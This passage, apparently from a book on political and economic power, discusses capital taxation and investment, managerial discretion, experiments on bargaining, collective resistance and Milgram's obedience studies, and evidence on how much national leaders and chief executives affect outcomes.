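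| Billions of dollars in the first year | No tax | 25% tax on all profits | 62.5% tax on withdrawn profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government collects | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Owners spend on themselves | 40 | 39 | 15 |
| Owners invest | 60 | 36 | 60 |

With the tax on all profits, nearly all of the $25 billion comes out of investment. The tax makes reinvesting less attractive by cutting the return on each new dollar from 10% to 7.5%. Fiorio and colleagues quote a passage in which Przeworski and Wallerstein describe this result, with extra income for workers reducing investment "dollar for dollar". But Przeworski and Wallerstein went on to reject this as a general claim, and the last column shows why. There, an owner loses 62.5 cents of every dollar she withdraws, whether she withdraws it this year or in ten years. Money she leaves in the firm still earns 10%, so she has no reason to invest less,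 and the tax falls entirely on her own consumption.

The dependence returns when owners expect the tax. Suppose the government announces in December that the 62.5% rate will start in January. If an owner withdraws a dollar at once and puts it in the bank, she still has a dollar in January. If she leaves it in the firm for another year, it grows to $1.10, but she keeps only about 41 cents after tax. She will therefore withdraw as much as she can before January, and investment will fall until the tax takes effect. This is what Przeworski and Wallerstein meant when they called the thesis false in a static sense but possibly true in a dynamic one. The example also supports part of Lindblom's claim that debate alone can do damage.

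A government could avoid the problem by acting without warning, but democratic parties usually campaign on their tax plans. One surprise may also lead investors to expect another. *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (Wallerstein and Przeworski 1995) applies the same distinction to capital that can leave the country. If taxes are stable, a government can collect a good deal from uninvested profits without reducing investment. Capital mobility weakens its position only when investors expect taxes to rise.

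The right tax is hard to administer in practice because officials have to distinguish a new machine from a company jet, and multinational firms can report their profits in countries that tax them less. Still, under the model, a fall in investment would not necessarily mean that no government can redistribute income under capitalism. The government might have chosen a poor tax or announced it too early.

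Fiorio and colleagues used American data from 1948 to 2022 to test the stronger version of the thesis, in which any gain for workers soon reverses. If it were true, the share of income going to ordinary workers should stay close to a fixed level. They did find nine of the predicted short cycles, in which a rising wage share preceded a fall in employment that brought wages down again. But the underlying share going to production and non-supervisory workers fell from about 60% in 1959 to about 40%, and it moved with union membership. Their earlier study of Britain from 1892 to 2018 also found more long-run variation than the thesis allows.

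These results are evidence against the idea that markets fix the division of income, but they offer less support for the idea that a government can shift it towards labour. In the American data, the trend in ordinary workers' share rose only during the 1950s, by about half a percentage point. The long decline shows that workers can lose a great deal, but it doesn't show how much they could have gained. The same analysis linked higher union membership to somewhat lower employment after a delay, as supporters of the thesis would expect.

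### How much a chief executive can spend on other aims

The same reasoning applies to a single firm, where it is easier to put a figure on discretion. Suppose the chief executive who is deciding whether to close the factory runs a company with $10 billion of capital. It earns 10% a year, or $1 billion, and investors will leave her in charge as long as they get 7%, or $700 million. She can then spend about $300 million a year on other aims:

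discretion = capital × (return earned − return investors accept)

She could keep the factory open at a loss of $40 million a year, pay more than the going wage and still buy a newspaper. If new rivals push the company's return down to 8%, she has $100 million to spare and can still afford the factory. At 7%, she has nothing to spare, and Marx's description fits her well.

The chief executive can keep spending $300 million a year on other aims only if investors accept a 7% return when another chief executive could give them 10%. To investors who want 7%, a company that pays out $700 million every year is worth $10 billion, and one that pays out $1 billion is worth about $14.3 billion. Someone could therefore buy the company, dismiss her, stop the spending and gain $4.3 billion. If a takeover costs $1.5 billion in fees and disruption, she is safe only while her spending on other aims lowers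 the company's value by less than that, which limits it to about $105 million a year.

Voting control removes this threat. Some founders keep most of the votes while owning a much smaller part of the company, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Investors who dislike what such a founder does can sell their shares, but someone else buys them and the capital stays in the company. The table compares the most that each kind of chief executive could spend in a year without running down the capital, assuming the company needs no new money and takeovers are too expensive to attempt.

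| Company's return | Hired chief executive | Founder with most of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $300 million | $1 billion |
| 8% | $100 million | $800 million |
| 7% | Nothing | $700 million |
| 0% | Nothing | Nothing |

A fall in the return from 10% to 7% removes all of the hired executive's discretion but less than a third of the founder's. Competition limits the founder only when it threatens the company's survival. If she owns 15% of the shares, every $100 million she spends on aims other than profit costs her $15 million and the other shareholders $85 million, so she has a strong temptation to keep spending.

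Managers do seem to use such freedom when they get it. In the 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003) that the affected companies raised wages, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and that their productivity and profits fell. So at least some closures depended on how much freedom managers had, and most of these managers apparently used it to make their lives easier.

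### When structural power weakens

Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, two American political scientists, argued in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002) that structural power varies a good deal over time and between political systems. Before the 1930s, individual states made most American social policy, and an employer who disliked one state's taxes could move to another. The Depression shifted much of this policy to the federal government, which firms could not escape so easily. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935 despite opposition from much of business.

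This fits Block's point about depressions and adds that the level at which a government acts also matters. Skocpol (1980) thought that Marxist explanations of the New Deal, of every kind, gave too little weight to parties and state agencies as independent forces. Even when an administration wants a reform and investors are too weak to stop it, there may be no department capable of carrying it out.

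Capital also depends on the state. A review in The New York Review of Books drew from Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* the general rule that markets exist only under the protection of political authority. Investors need courts to enforce their contracts and police to guard their warehouses. By Emerson's rule, that need gives the state power over them. A country with reliable courts and millions of rich customers can tax a firm more heavily than one that offers only cheap labour. In *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* (Acemoglu, 2005), a self-interested ruler can tax so heavily that economic activity suffers, but citizens may accept high taxes when they expect the state to spend enough of the money on public goods.

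The people who write the rules of competition have control that competitors lack. Competition kept any one Staffordshire pottery owner from shortening children's hours alone, but Parliament could bind all the owners, and it did so in 1864 by extending the Factory Acts to potteries. Similarly, investors can move money abroad quickly only where the law lets them, and wartime governments have often stopped them.

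A rule-maker controls the result only if the rule covers most of the competitors. If foreign potters had been able to undersell the British ones by working children longer, Parliament would have faced the same problem with other governments that Wedgwood faced with other firms. Lawmakers can solve this kind of coordination problem among the people they govern, but they need treaties to solve it between governments.

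### Are capitalists powerful or lucky?

Keith Dowding, who defended resources as a measure of power, accepted that governments look after investors' interests but doubted that this alone shows investors are powerful. In *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991), he argued that capitalists are often "systematically lucky". The philosopher Brian Barry had defined luck as getting what one wants without trying. A government that hopes for re-election wants growth, growth depends on investment, and policies that encourage investment happen to suit capitalists. They benefit because of their place in society, and would even if they never lobbied anyone. Dowding agreed that capitalists often have power as well.

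Suppose one investor among ten thousand wants higher taxes on capital and promises to keep investing if they come. The government still doesn't raise them, because it worries that the other 9,999 might stop investing. She has the same wealth and place in the economy as they do, but she doesn't get the policy she wants. The others get theirs only because they all want the same thing.

Barry thought that Dowding had conceded too little. If ministers drop a tax because they expect investors to leave, investors have affected the decision, even though none of them made a threat. Calling this luck repeats the exercise fallacy of counting only the power that people visibly use. Investors would be lucky if a government favoured them out of affection, but here it favours them because it fears something they are able to do.

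Barry seems to be right about investors as a group, and Dowding about nearly every individual investor. Investors meet Lukes's condition for attributing power to a group, because they can withdraw their money without coordinating. They would have to coordinate to stay, though, because even if they all preferred the tax and better schools, each would still be tempted to move her own money first. So the group can block a policy almost automatically, but nobody in it can choose to let the policy through.

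Luck can also result from earlier power. Investors today benefit from rules that let money cross borders freely, and some of them, or their predecessors, lobbied for those rules. Where that lobbying changed the outcome, the investors' apparent luck comes partly from control that somebody exercised decades ago.

The case for luck is weakest when a single investor is large enough to matter. Hans Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies Lindblom's ideas to Elon Musk's dealings with the government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a giant factory. Officials who hope to attract ten thousand small investors have to guess what those investors will do, and no single one can change that guess. But if officials want one factory, they have to find out what its owner wants, and they may have to change their policy if he changes his mind.

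## Laboratory experiments on dependence and joint refusal

An outsider who sees a manager give in to a worker can't easily tell whether the manager needed the worker or agreed with him. Experimenters avoid this problem by creating the dependence themselves. They assign people to positions at random and decide who may deal with whom and how much people lose when someone refuses. If the people in one position consistently do better, the position is almost certainly the reason.

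The method sacrifices realism. *Experimenting with Networks* (2025) notes that laboratory experiments sometimes use low stakes and small, artificial networks. Participants are paid and leave after an hour or two, and none has served for years under the person giving the orders. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which way dependence pushes people than of how strongly it would affect a colonel or a plant manager.

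### Bargaining on a line of three

The sociologist Karen Cook worked with Emerson to test his rule that one person's power equals the other's dependence. In 1983 they and two colleagues introduced the design that most later researchers used. *Social Exchange Networks*, a review by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016), describes it. Each participant gets a random position in a network and keeps it. Two linked participants can divide a pool of points by exchanging offers. If they don't agree before time runs out, neither gets anything. Each person can make only one deal per round.

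Suppose Ana and Carl can each trade only with Bea, and every deal divides 24 points. In the first round, Ana and Bea agree on 12 each, so Carl gets nothing. In the next round, Carl offers Bea 14. Ana, now left out, offers 16, and the bidding continues until Ana and Carl are competing to keep a few points.

Cook and Toshio Yamagishi later turned Emerson's rule into a prediction about where such bargaining ends. They expected a deal to settle where both sides would lose the same amount by turning to their next-best option. If Ana's share is x, then:

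Ana's loss = x − 0

Bea's loss = (24 − x) − what Carl offers Bea

Carl is in the same position as Ana, so he offers Bea the same 24 − x, and Bea would lose nothing by switching. The two losses are equal only if x is zero, so Bea should get all 24 points. In one set of experiments, though, the middle person's share was about five-sixths, or 20 points out of 24, according to David Easley and Jon Kleinberg's textbook *Networks, Crowds, and Markets* (2010). The outer two would then average 2 points each per round.

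If Ana and Carl bargain as one, Bea has nobody else to bargain with. Her loss becomes 24 − x, which equals Ana and Carl's loss when x is 12. Ana and Carl can split those 12 points and get 6 each, three times as much as when they compete.

In 1984, Cook and Mary Gillmore tested whether people would unite in this way. They gave one member of a three-person group an advantage by varying how much each trade was worth, and let the two weaker members form a coalition. Neuhofer and colleagues report that the weaker members united, and did so more often when the imbalance was greater. The coalition and the strong member then divided the profits almost equally.

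This is what Emerson expected, but the experimenters had done much of the organising by offering a coalition as an option. If nothing bound Ana to the agreement, she could secretly offer Bea 13 points and keep 11, nearly double her half of the coalition's 12. In the experiments in *The Structural Embeddedness of Collective Goods*, weak participants could gain from uniting in some kinds of network but not in others.

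### Leverage that nobody notices

In the 1983 study, the researchers hid other people's profits from the participants so that feelings about fairness would affect the bargaining less. People in strong positions still gained from their positions. *Actors' Responses to Outcomes in Exchange Networks* tested the likely mechanism behind this advantage in five networks. People who were left out of deals generally lowered their demands, and people who kept getting deals raised theirs, neither of which requires understanding the network. The two responses differed in size and changed with experience.

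The 1983 network had five people in a row. The person in the centre could trade with either neighbour, but each neighbour could also trade with someone at the end of the row who had no good alternative, so the neighbours had the advantage over the person in the centre. An executive through whom every decision passes could be in the same weak position if everyone she deals with can turn instead to someone who needs them more.

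A 1978 experiment by Cook and Emerson tested the other half of dependence, which is how much people want what someone else can provide. Everyone had the same number of possible partners, but in some groups trades with one member were worth more, and that member kept an advantage over the others. In groups where all trades were worth the same, the gap between members almost disappeared.

Emerson's rule has done better at predicting who gains than how much. When David Willer and Pamela Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008, Cook and Yamagishi's version came ninth. A model that Willer had helped develop came first, so the ranking warrants some caution. But precise predictions such as Bea's 24 points were never very close to what people did.

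The effect may also be weaker among people who know each other. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* predicted that people would press their advantage less when they did each other favours without a binding agreement, and its experiment partly supported this. In *Network structure and emotion in exchange relations*, a shared group identity made central participants exploit the others less. Colleagues trade favours and share an identity more than strangers in a laboratory do, so a manager may get less out of a strong position than these experiments suggest.

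### A leader who divides two subjects

Unlike participants in the trading experiments, the two subjects in Cason and Mui's confiscation game can't walk away from a bad offer. They can stop the leader only by resisting together, and he can buy one of them off with a share of what he takes from the other.

In *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (2007), Cason and Mui first studied people who played with new partners every round. Without communication, leaders left both subjects alone only 7% of the time. When subjects could send each other nonbinding messages about whether they intended to resist, this rose to between 25% and 37%, depending on whether they communicated before or after the leader's decision. When leaders could read the messages, subjects wrote different ones, and leaders used them to choose their victims. Rigdon and Smith replicated the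 main effect of communication in 2010.

Cason and Mui then added sessions in which groups stayed together, for a total of 522 participants at an American and an Australian university. Most sessions lasted about fifty rounds. The instructions did not mention leaders or victims, so participants could not simply act out a story about tyranny.

Leaders soon learned not to take from both subjects at once. Nearly half of such attempts came in the first ten rounds, when joint resistance defeated 69% of them. After that, more than 95% of confiscations targeted one subject and rewarded the other. The table gives results from round 21 onwards. Joint resistance is the share of these divisive confiscations that both subjects resisted.

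| Length of time with the same group | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, with messages | Leader takes, no messages | Leader takes, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 7.1% | 14.8% | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Eight rounds | 8.4% | 16.0% | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| A random number of rounds | 9.5% | 26.9% | 87.9% | 53.2% |
| All fifty rounds | 14.0% | 22.4% | 67.4% | 44.3% |

A leader earns 6 units by leaving everyone alone, 8 by successfully taking from one subject, and nothing if both subjects resist. Taking therefore earns more on average if joint resistance occurs less than a quarter of the time. Joint resistance exceeded that level in only one of the eight conditions. Messages roughly doubled it in most conditions, but usually from such a low level that taking still earned the leader more on average.

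Results varied widely around these averages. Among the sessions where groups stayed together throughout and could send messages, joint resistance ranged from 0% to 89%, even though the rules were identical. We would expect such a spread under the coordination model.

The favoured subject's message mattered most. Both subjects resisted less than 4% of the time when only the victim had announced an intention to resist, and between 48% and 70% of the time when both had. Some favoured subjects were willing to give up money to stop the leader, but a victim who hadn't heard from them had little reason to expect this.

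Leaders retaliated against favoured subjects who resisted. When the favoured subject resisted alone in the first round of the eight-round games, the leader made that person the next victim in 8 of 9 cases. When both subjects resisted, the leader still targeted the favoured one in 10 of 13 cases. To test how much this threat mattered, Cason and Mui reshuffled the subjects' labels every round so that leaders couldn't tell who had resisted earlier. Resistance by favoured subjects rose from 13% to 30%, and joint resistance rose from 8% to 25%.

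In the eight-round games, hiding who had resisted raised joint resistance more than letting the subjects talk, which raised it only to 16%. Cason and Mui infer that leaders have good reason to make their subordinates' conversations visible, and they mention a Chinese rule that required microblog users to register under their real names. A ruler who can identify people who help others resist may be able to tolerate a fair amount of complaining.

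Judging by participants' typical earnings, refusing alone cost a person roughly ten cents, yet most confiscations still succeeded. The threat of prison would presumably make people more reluctant to refuse alone, but a real confiscation might also make them angrier than losing a few units in a game, so the percentages don't carry over to any actual regime.

### Milgram's two peers who refused

Cason and Mui's subjects needed each other for resistance to work, but a participant in the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s could end the session by himself.

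Milgram (1963) told participants that they were helping with a study of punishment and learning. An experimenter ordered each of them to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks, using a machine with 30 levels from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the man was working for Milgram. In the first experiment, 26 of the 40 participants (65%) continued to the highest level, according to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*. The textbook account in W. W. Norton's *Obedience to Authority* gives almost the same rate, 62.5%, for a version in which participants could hear the man scream that he had a heart condition.

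In a condition that Milgram reported in 1965, each participant sat at the shock machine with two actors posing as fellow participants. One actor refused to go on at 150 volts and the other at 210. The experimenter then told the participant to continue alone, and only 4 of 40 went to 450 volts. When both actors obeyed throughout, 29 of 40 participants went to 450 volts, only slightly more than when participants worked alone. Seeing others refuse therefore affected participants much more than seeing others obey.

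Most participants who stopped denied that the other two had been the deciding factor. Many were probably mistaken, because 36 of 40 stopped in this condition and only 14 of 40 did in a comparable condition without peers.

The participant could have stopped the shocks at any point and kept his pay, so the actors' refusal did not make his own more effective or safer. Perhaps seeing two people quit made quitting seem reasonable to him, or convinced him that the victim was really in pain. Either way, it affected his willingness to refuse, whereas the messages in Cason and Mui's game mostly affected whether refusing was worth the cost. A leader could therefore have reason to worry about a single public refusal even when each subordinate could already stop the order alone.

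Researchers disagree about how much Milgram's numbers show. Only a little over half of his participants said afterwards that they had fully believed the shocks were painful. The psychologist Gina Perry and colleagues reported in 2020 that the believers tended to stop earlier than the doubters, so the usual figure of about 65% probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. Perry also found from the recordings that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people who wanted to stop. If he pressed harder in some conditions than in others, comparisons between them are less exact, though this alone seems unlikely to explain a fall from 26 people to 4.

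It is also unclear whether the participants were obeying orders. The psychologist Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2006, and none of his participants continued after being told they had no other choice, the most direct command in the script. Until then, they may have continued because they wanted to help with research they thought was valuable. That would fit Sharp's view that rulers need willing help as well as outward compliance.

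Burger stopped everyone after 150 volts for ethical reasons, and Scientific American describes the obedience he found as only slightly lower than Milgram's. In another version, participants first watched one other person refuse, and 19 of 30 were ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 28 of 40 in the ordinary version. That difference could easily be due to chance. One refuser may be too few to have an effect. Burger's refuser also quit early, before the victim had demanded to be let out, so participants may have thought him squeamish. The evidence for the striking result with two refusers still comes from only forty men in New Haven.

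In another of Milgram's group conditions, the participant did a secondary task while someone else pressed the shock switch. Of 40 participants, 37 stayed to the end, the highest rate in the project, as an essay in the Dublin Review of Books notes. This condition is closer to how large organisations work, because most of the people who carry out a ruler's orders, such as clerks and drivers, also do supporting tasks and don't inflict the harm themselves.

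## What changes when a leader suddenly dies or is replaced

An experimenter can assign strangers to positions in a bargaining game but can't assign presidents to countries. Comparing how a country does under different presidents is a poor substitute, because leaders often lose office when things are going badly. If the economy recovers after a president is replaced during a recession, the successor may deserve the credit, or the recession may have ended on its own.

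Fatal heart attacks avoid this problem because their timing has little to do with the economy. If growth changes more after these deaths than it usually does from one period to the next, the change of leader is probably the reason. This comparison directly tests the claim that anyone else in the post would have done the same.

### Growth after a leader's death

The economists Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 65 died in office from natural causes and 12 in accidents. They excluded assassinations because assassins may strike during a crisis. For 57 of the 77 deaths, they could compare economic growth in the five years before the year of the death with growth in the five years after it.

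In some countries, economic growth changed sharply after the leader died. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao, in the years with data, and by 5.9% a year after he died. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4% a year. In many of the other countries growth changed little, and across all 57 deaths the average change was close to zero. But the average could also be close to zero if some leaders were better than their successors and others worse, so Jones and Olken tested whether the changes were unusually large in either direction.

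Suppose that growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σ for reasons unrelated to the leader. (The standard deviation is a measure of spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about one case in six is more than one standard deviation above average.) Suppose also that leaders differ in their effect on growth with a standard deviation of θ, and that a successor's quality is unrelated to the predecessor's. The change between two five-year averages then has a variance of 2σ²/5 from luck and 2θ² from the change of leader. Dividing the total by the part due to luck gives

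J = 1 + 5θ²/σ²

If leaders make no difference, J is 1. Jones and Olken's estimate was 1.31, so the variance of growth changes around these deaths was 31% higher than chance alone would produce. With σ at about 6 percentage points, θ is roughly 1.5 points, so a leader one standard deviation better than average would add about 1.5 points a year to growth. Over a decade, that would make a country about 15% richer.

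Luck alone would produce a result this strong about 6% of the time by one statistical test and 2% by the other. The evidence was stronger when the analysis included only leaders who had held office for at least two years. When the analysis was repeated as if each death had happened five or six years earlier, it found nothing unusual at those dates.

A sudden death might also disrupt a government no matter who takes over, and with this method that disruption could look like a difference between leaders. Jones and Olken tried to rule that out by ignoring the first year or two under the successor. The effect mostly remained, though one of the two tests no longer detected it when they skipped two years.

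### Shuffling the leaders

In *Leadership or luck?*, the political scientists Berry and Fowler (2021) tested whether leaders affect economic growth without relying on sudden deaths. They measured how much of the variation in a country's growth was explained by who was in office each year. Then they shuffled the order of the leaders within each country, keeping the length of each leader's term the same, and measured again. If the real order explains growth better than nearly all the shuffled ones, leaders probably affect growth.

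For example, suppose a country grows by 4% in each of leader A's two years and by 1% in leader B's only year. In the real order, who was in office explains all the variation in growth. If B had come first, A's two years would have had growth of 4% and 1%, and who was in office would explain only a quarter of the variation. One such country is too little evidence, because the real order has an even chance of fitting better by luck, but that luck should cancel out across many countries and terms.

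The shuffling is necessary because even random terms of office can appear to explain much of the variation in an outcome. When Berry and Fowler gave American mayors random terms in their data, the mayors still appeared to account for 61% of the variation in employment. Employment changes slowly, so any long term in office is likely to coincide with a period of high or low employment. The mayors' real terms explained no more of the variation than the random ones.

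The evidence of an effect was much stronger for national leaders. In data from 1876 to 2010, the actual order of leaders explained more of the variation in economic growth than all but 3 of 1,000 random reorderings did. Berry and Fowler estimated that differences between leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries, and that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year.

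That is almost exactly what Jones and Olken found. This agreement is the best reason to believe the figure, because the two methods have different weaknesses. Shuffling could mislead if voters or generals remove leaders after bad years, although Berry and Fowler's simulations suggest this has little effect on their results. Using only deaths from illness avoids that problem but leaves just 57 cases, and the deaths themselves may cause disruption.

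### Autocracies and democracies

Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who led Ivory Coast as president for 33 years until he died in office, said of his government, "There is only a number one: that's me". The evidence suggests he was partly right. Among the 29 autocrats in Jones and Olken's sample, a one-standard-deviation difference between leaders changed annual economic growth by about 2.1 percentage points. They detected no effect among the 22 democratic leaders.

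Jones and Olken found the strongest effect among the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, and no effect among the fifteen whose countries had parties. These groups are very small, but the pattern makes sense because a party gives a ruler's supporters somewhere to meet and act together, and it can keep policy steady when the ruler dies. Jones and Olken also detected no effect in the poorest third of countries, and suggest that weak states may limit what a leader can do.

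Berry and Fowler found strong evidence of leader effects in countries that had changed regime, some evidence in countries that had always been autocracies, and very little in countries that had always been democracies. They point out that democratic leaders may still matter a great deal. If elections reliably produce leaders of similar ability, replacing one with another will change little, even though replacing either with a random citizen might be a disaster.

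There is good evidence that autocrats affect growth, but only modest evidence that they affect it more than elected leaders do. Finding an effect in one small group and not in another does not show that the groups differ. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the spread of leaders' effects on growth at 1.35 points in autocracies and countries in transition and 1.04 points in established democracies, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

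### Why so few leaders stand out

Easterly and Pennings also tried to work out which leaders had been good or bad for growth. They studied 646 leaders who had served at least three years, and compared growth under each one with growth under the country's other leaders and in the same region at the time. They could say with 95% confidence that the leader had made a difference in only 44 cases, about 7%.

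This is consistent with the evidence that leaders matter. Easterly and Pennings's own estimate of the spread across all leaders was 1.3 points, close to the figure from the other two studies. But growth also varies by about 5 points from year to year for other reasons, such as harvests, commodity prices and data errors, and few leaders stay in office long enough for these to average out.

Suppose that a country grows 3 points faster than normal throughout a leader's time in office. Some of that is probably luck. If leaders' true effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and yearly luck has one of 5, and if we ignore lasting differences between countries, the best estimate of the leader's own contribution is

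3 × 1.5² / (1.5² + 5²/years in office)

| Years in office | Best estimate of leader's effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 points | −2.0 to 3.2 |
| 6 | 1.1 points | −1.3 to 3.4 |
| 20 | 1.9 points | 0.2 to 3.7 |

After six excellent years, we still can't be confident that the leader did any good at all; that would take about eighteen years at the same pace. But with 600 such leaders, we can easily tell that they differ. Luck alone would give their six-year averages a variance of about 4.2, while luck and real differences together would give 6.4. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance in a group of this size.

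In professional American football, too, Berry and Fowler found clear evidence that coaches affect how often their teams win. But across the league's entire history, they could not confidently distinguish any coach's record over his first four seasons from luck.

The noise also explains why autocrats do not dominate Easterly and Pennings's list. Democratic leaders made up 27% of the sample but 36% of those who stood out (16 of 44). Growth is nearly twice as volatile in autocracies, so larger differences between autocrats are harder to see. They put this slightly more cautiously in the abstract of the 2025 version, writing that leaders of non-democratic countries are "not much more likely" to stand out.

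Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, is not among the 44. China's growth was very volatile and was also high under most of its other leaders. Easterly and Pennings concede that their method would give too little credit to a leader who permanently changed a country, since that leader's successors share the benefit.

A country's average growth under a leader is a poor guide to the leader's own effect on growth. In simulations, estimates based on it had errors more than twice as large as estimates that assumed all leaders were identical. This makes it harder for supporters to restrain a leader, because generals or voters who would abandon an incompetent ruler must first work out that he is incompetent, and he can plausibly blame bad luck for years.

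### Making a difference without being in control

Haiti's Raoul Cédras has the worst record on Easterly and Pennings's list, with an estimated effect of −3.5 points a year. He led the coup that overthrew the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991. Other countries responded with trade sanctions, and the economy shrank in each of the next three years, by 15% in the last of them. Cédras greatly affected Haiti's economy, but he presumably did not want it to collapse, and he could not get the sanctions lifted without giving up power.

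These methods all compare one leader with another, and a leader can make a difference by blundering, provoking foreigners or being too ill to work. But a leader has control only if that same leader could have changed the result by choosing differently. A change in growth after a ruler dies is therefore good evidence that rulers are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show whether the ruler got the results they intended. Some of the effect attributed to a leader may even be someone else's work. Emílio Médici, the president of Brazil in the early 1970s, is one of the 44 leaders who stood out, though people often credit the boom of those years to his finance minister.

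A succession can also hide a leader's influence. When Hafez al-Assad of Syria died in 2000, his son took over. If a son rules much as his father did, comparing the two won't show how much difference either of them makes. Jones and Olken acknowledge that their test would miss even very powerful leaders if successors were similar enough.

How much a leader appears to matter also depends on which outcome researchers measure. Berry and Fowler found that American governors affect state revenue, federal aid and property crime, but could not detect an effect on incomes or employment. This is roughly what one would expect, since governors can propose taxes but don't decide where millions of people work. Similarly, Jones and Olken found that inflation often changed after an autocrat died, which suggests that autocrats strongly influence monetary policy.

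Growth is a demanding test of a leader's influence because it depends on so many people, and many rulers care more about other things. A ruler can imprison thousands of opponents or start a border war without changing measured growth much, so a finding of no effect on growth does not show that leaders have no effect on war or repression. Jones and Olken looked for changes in armed conflict after leaders' deaths and found none, but they warned that conflicts were too rare in their sample to rule out an effect.

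Evidence of control is stronger when results move in the direction the leader favours. Fowler (2026), in *Do party leaders influence roll-call voting in congress?*, found that in the US Congress, when a relatively extreme party leader replaces a moderate one, the party's other members cast more extreme votes, and the reverse happens when a moderate takes over. Members who had not supported the new leader's bid for the post also shifted, so the change can't be explained only by the party having already moved and picked a leader to match.

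### When assassins hit or miss

Most autocrats presumably want their regime to last, so whether it survives them is better evidence of their control than economic growth is. Jones and Olken studied this using another kind of accident, the outcome of assassination attempts. Assassins choose when to attack, but whether the leader then dies is largely a matter of luck. In 1939, bad weather grounded Hitler's plane, so he left a Munich beer hall early to catch a train, 13 minutes before a bomb went off that would probably have killed him. In 1976, a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, and killed several bystanders.

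Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, found 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. They compared successes with failures among the 251 attempts in which the assassin used the weapon. Before the attempts, the countries where they succeeded and those where they failed had been similar in their institutions, involvement in war and most other respects.

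When an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy by the following year than when the autocrat survived an attempt. The gap was 19 points after ten years but much smaller after twenty. Killing a democratic leader had no detectable effect on institutions.

A gap in outcomes between successful and failed assassination attempts could also arise because autocrats who survive crack down on their opponents. To check, Jones and Olken compared both kinds of attempt with similar years in which nobody tried to kill the leader. Nearly all of the gap came from the successful attempts. But this comparison is less reliable, because assassins do not choose their years at random.

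So some autocracies seem to depend on a particular person. That fits both the idea that the ruler imposes the regime on everyone else and Kavka's account, in which people obey because they expect others to obey. If those expectations centre on one man, his death could end the regime even if he had little freedom to change it while alive. Natural and accidental deaths led to much smaller changes in institutions than killings did, and only in the most extreme autocracies. Perhaps an ageing ruler has time to arrange a succession, or perhaps a killing changes people's expectations in a way that an illness does not.

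The assassinations also affected wars, an effect the study of natural deaths had not detected. Killing a leader made a smaller conflict about 33 percentage points more likely to intensify. There was weaker evidence that it hastened the end of major wars, and none that it affected whether new ones began. These results suggest that leaders matter in wartime, but we can't conclude much about how, because the estimates come from few cases and the effects run in opposite directions.

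### Chief executives

Business offers further evidence because executives move between firms. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed about 500 top managers who had each worked for at least two large American companies. If a company buys more rivals than expected while a certain manager is there, and her next company does the same, she may have a taste for takeovers. The study estimated a "fixed effect" for each manager, meaning the pattern in company behaviour that follows her from firm to firm, after allowing for each company's own habits and circumstances. Adding these effects explained, on average, over four percentage points more of the variation in company policies. They were especially important for takeovers, dividends and cost-cutting.

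Bertrand and Schoar noted two ways to read such a pattern. A manager may impose her style on a company whose board is too weak to stop her. Or the board may want takeovers and hire someone known for them, in which case the manager still brings about the change but the board has chosen the direction.

Later work raised doubts about whether there was much of a pattern. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate the study and generally found weaker effects. They then randomly assigned managers to companies where they had never worked, and these fictional careers explained company policies about as well as the real ones. Berry and Fowler's shuffling test, applied to nearly 600 large American companies, detected an effect of chief executives on only one of nine measures, the amount of cash the company held. The test was more sensitive for chief executives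 than for national leaders, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain why it found so little. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, did find that differences in exposure to market risk follow managers from firm to firm, but they also relied on tracking managers who move, so the same doubt may apply.

Deaths and illnesses help to separate a chief executive's choices from the board's. In 2013 Fee, Hadlock and Pierce reported in *Managers with and without Style* that company policies changed no more than usual when a chief executive left for reasons such as death or ill health. Policies changed more after other departures, including those in which the board might have wanted a new direction. This supports the view that boards often decide on the change and then look for someone to carry it out.

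Yet chief executives do affect how well their companies perform. In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon studied Danish companies whose chief executives were hospitalized. Profitability fell in these companies, but not in the same way when other senior executives were ill.

These findings are compatible because they involve different comparisons. A hospital stay lets us compare a company with and without its chief executive at work, whereas a death eventually lets us compare her with a successor. A company may need somebody competent in the post every day and still do about as well under any of several candidates. Such a chief executive has little leverage, like the engineer once the contractor arrives.

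Share prices show the effect of losing a leader sooner, since they reflect what investors expect from the successor. If investors think the next chief executive will be just as good as the last, the price should hardly move. In 1985 Johnson and three colleagues published a study of American executives who had died suddenly, and found that prices tended to rise when the executive had founded the company. Investors may have been hoping for a takeover that the founder had blocked, or for an end to projects that only the founder wanted. In either case, they thought the founder had been reducing the value of their shares, and they had not been able to stop it.

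## Records of rulers and owners who lost their backing

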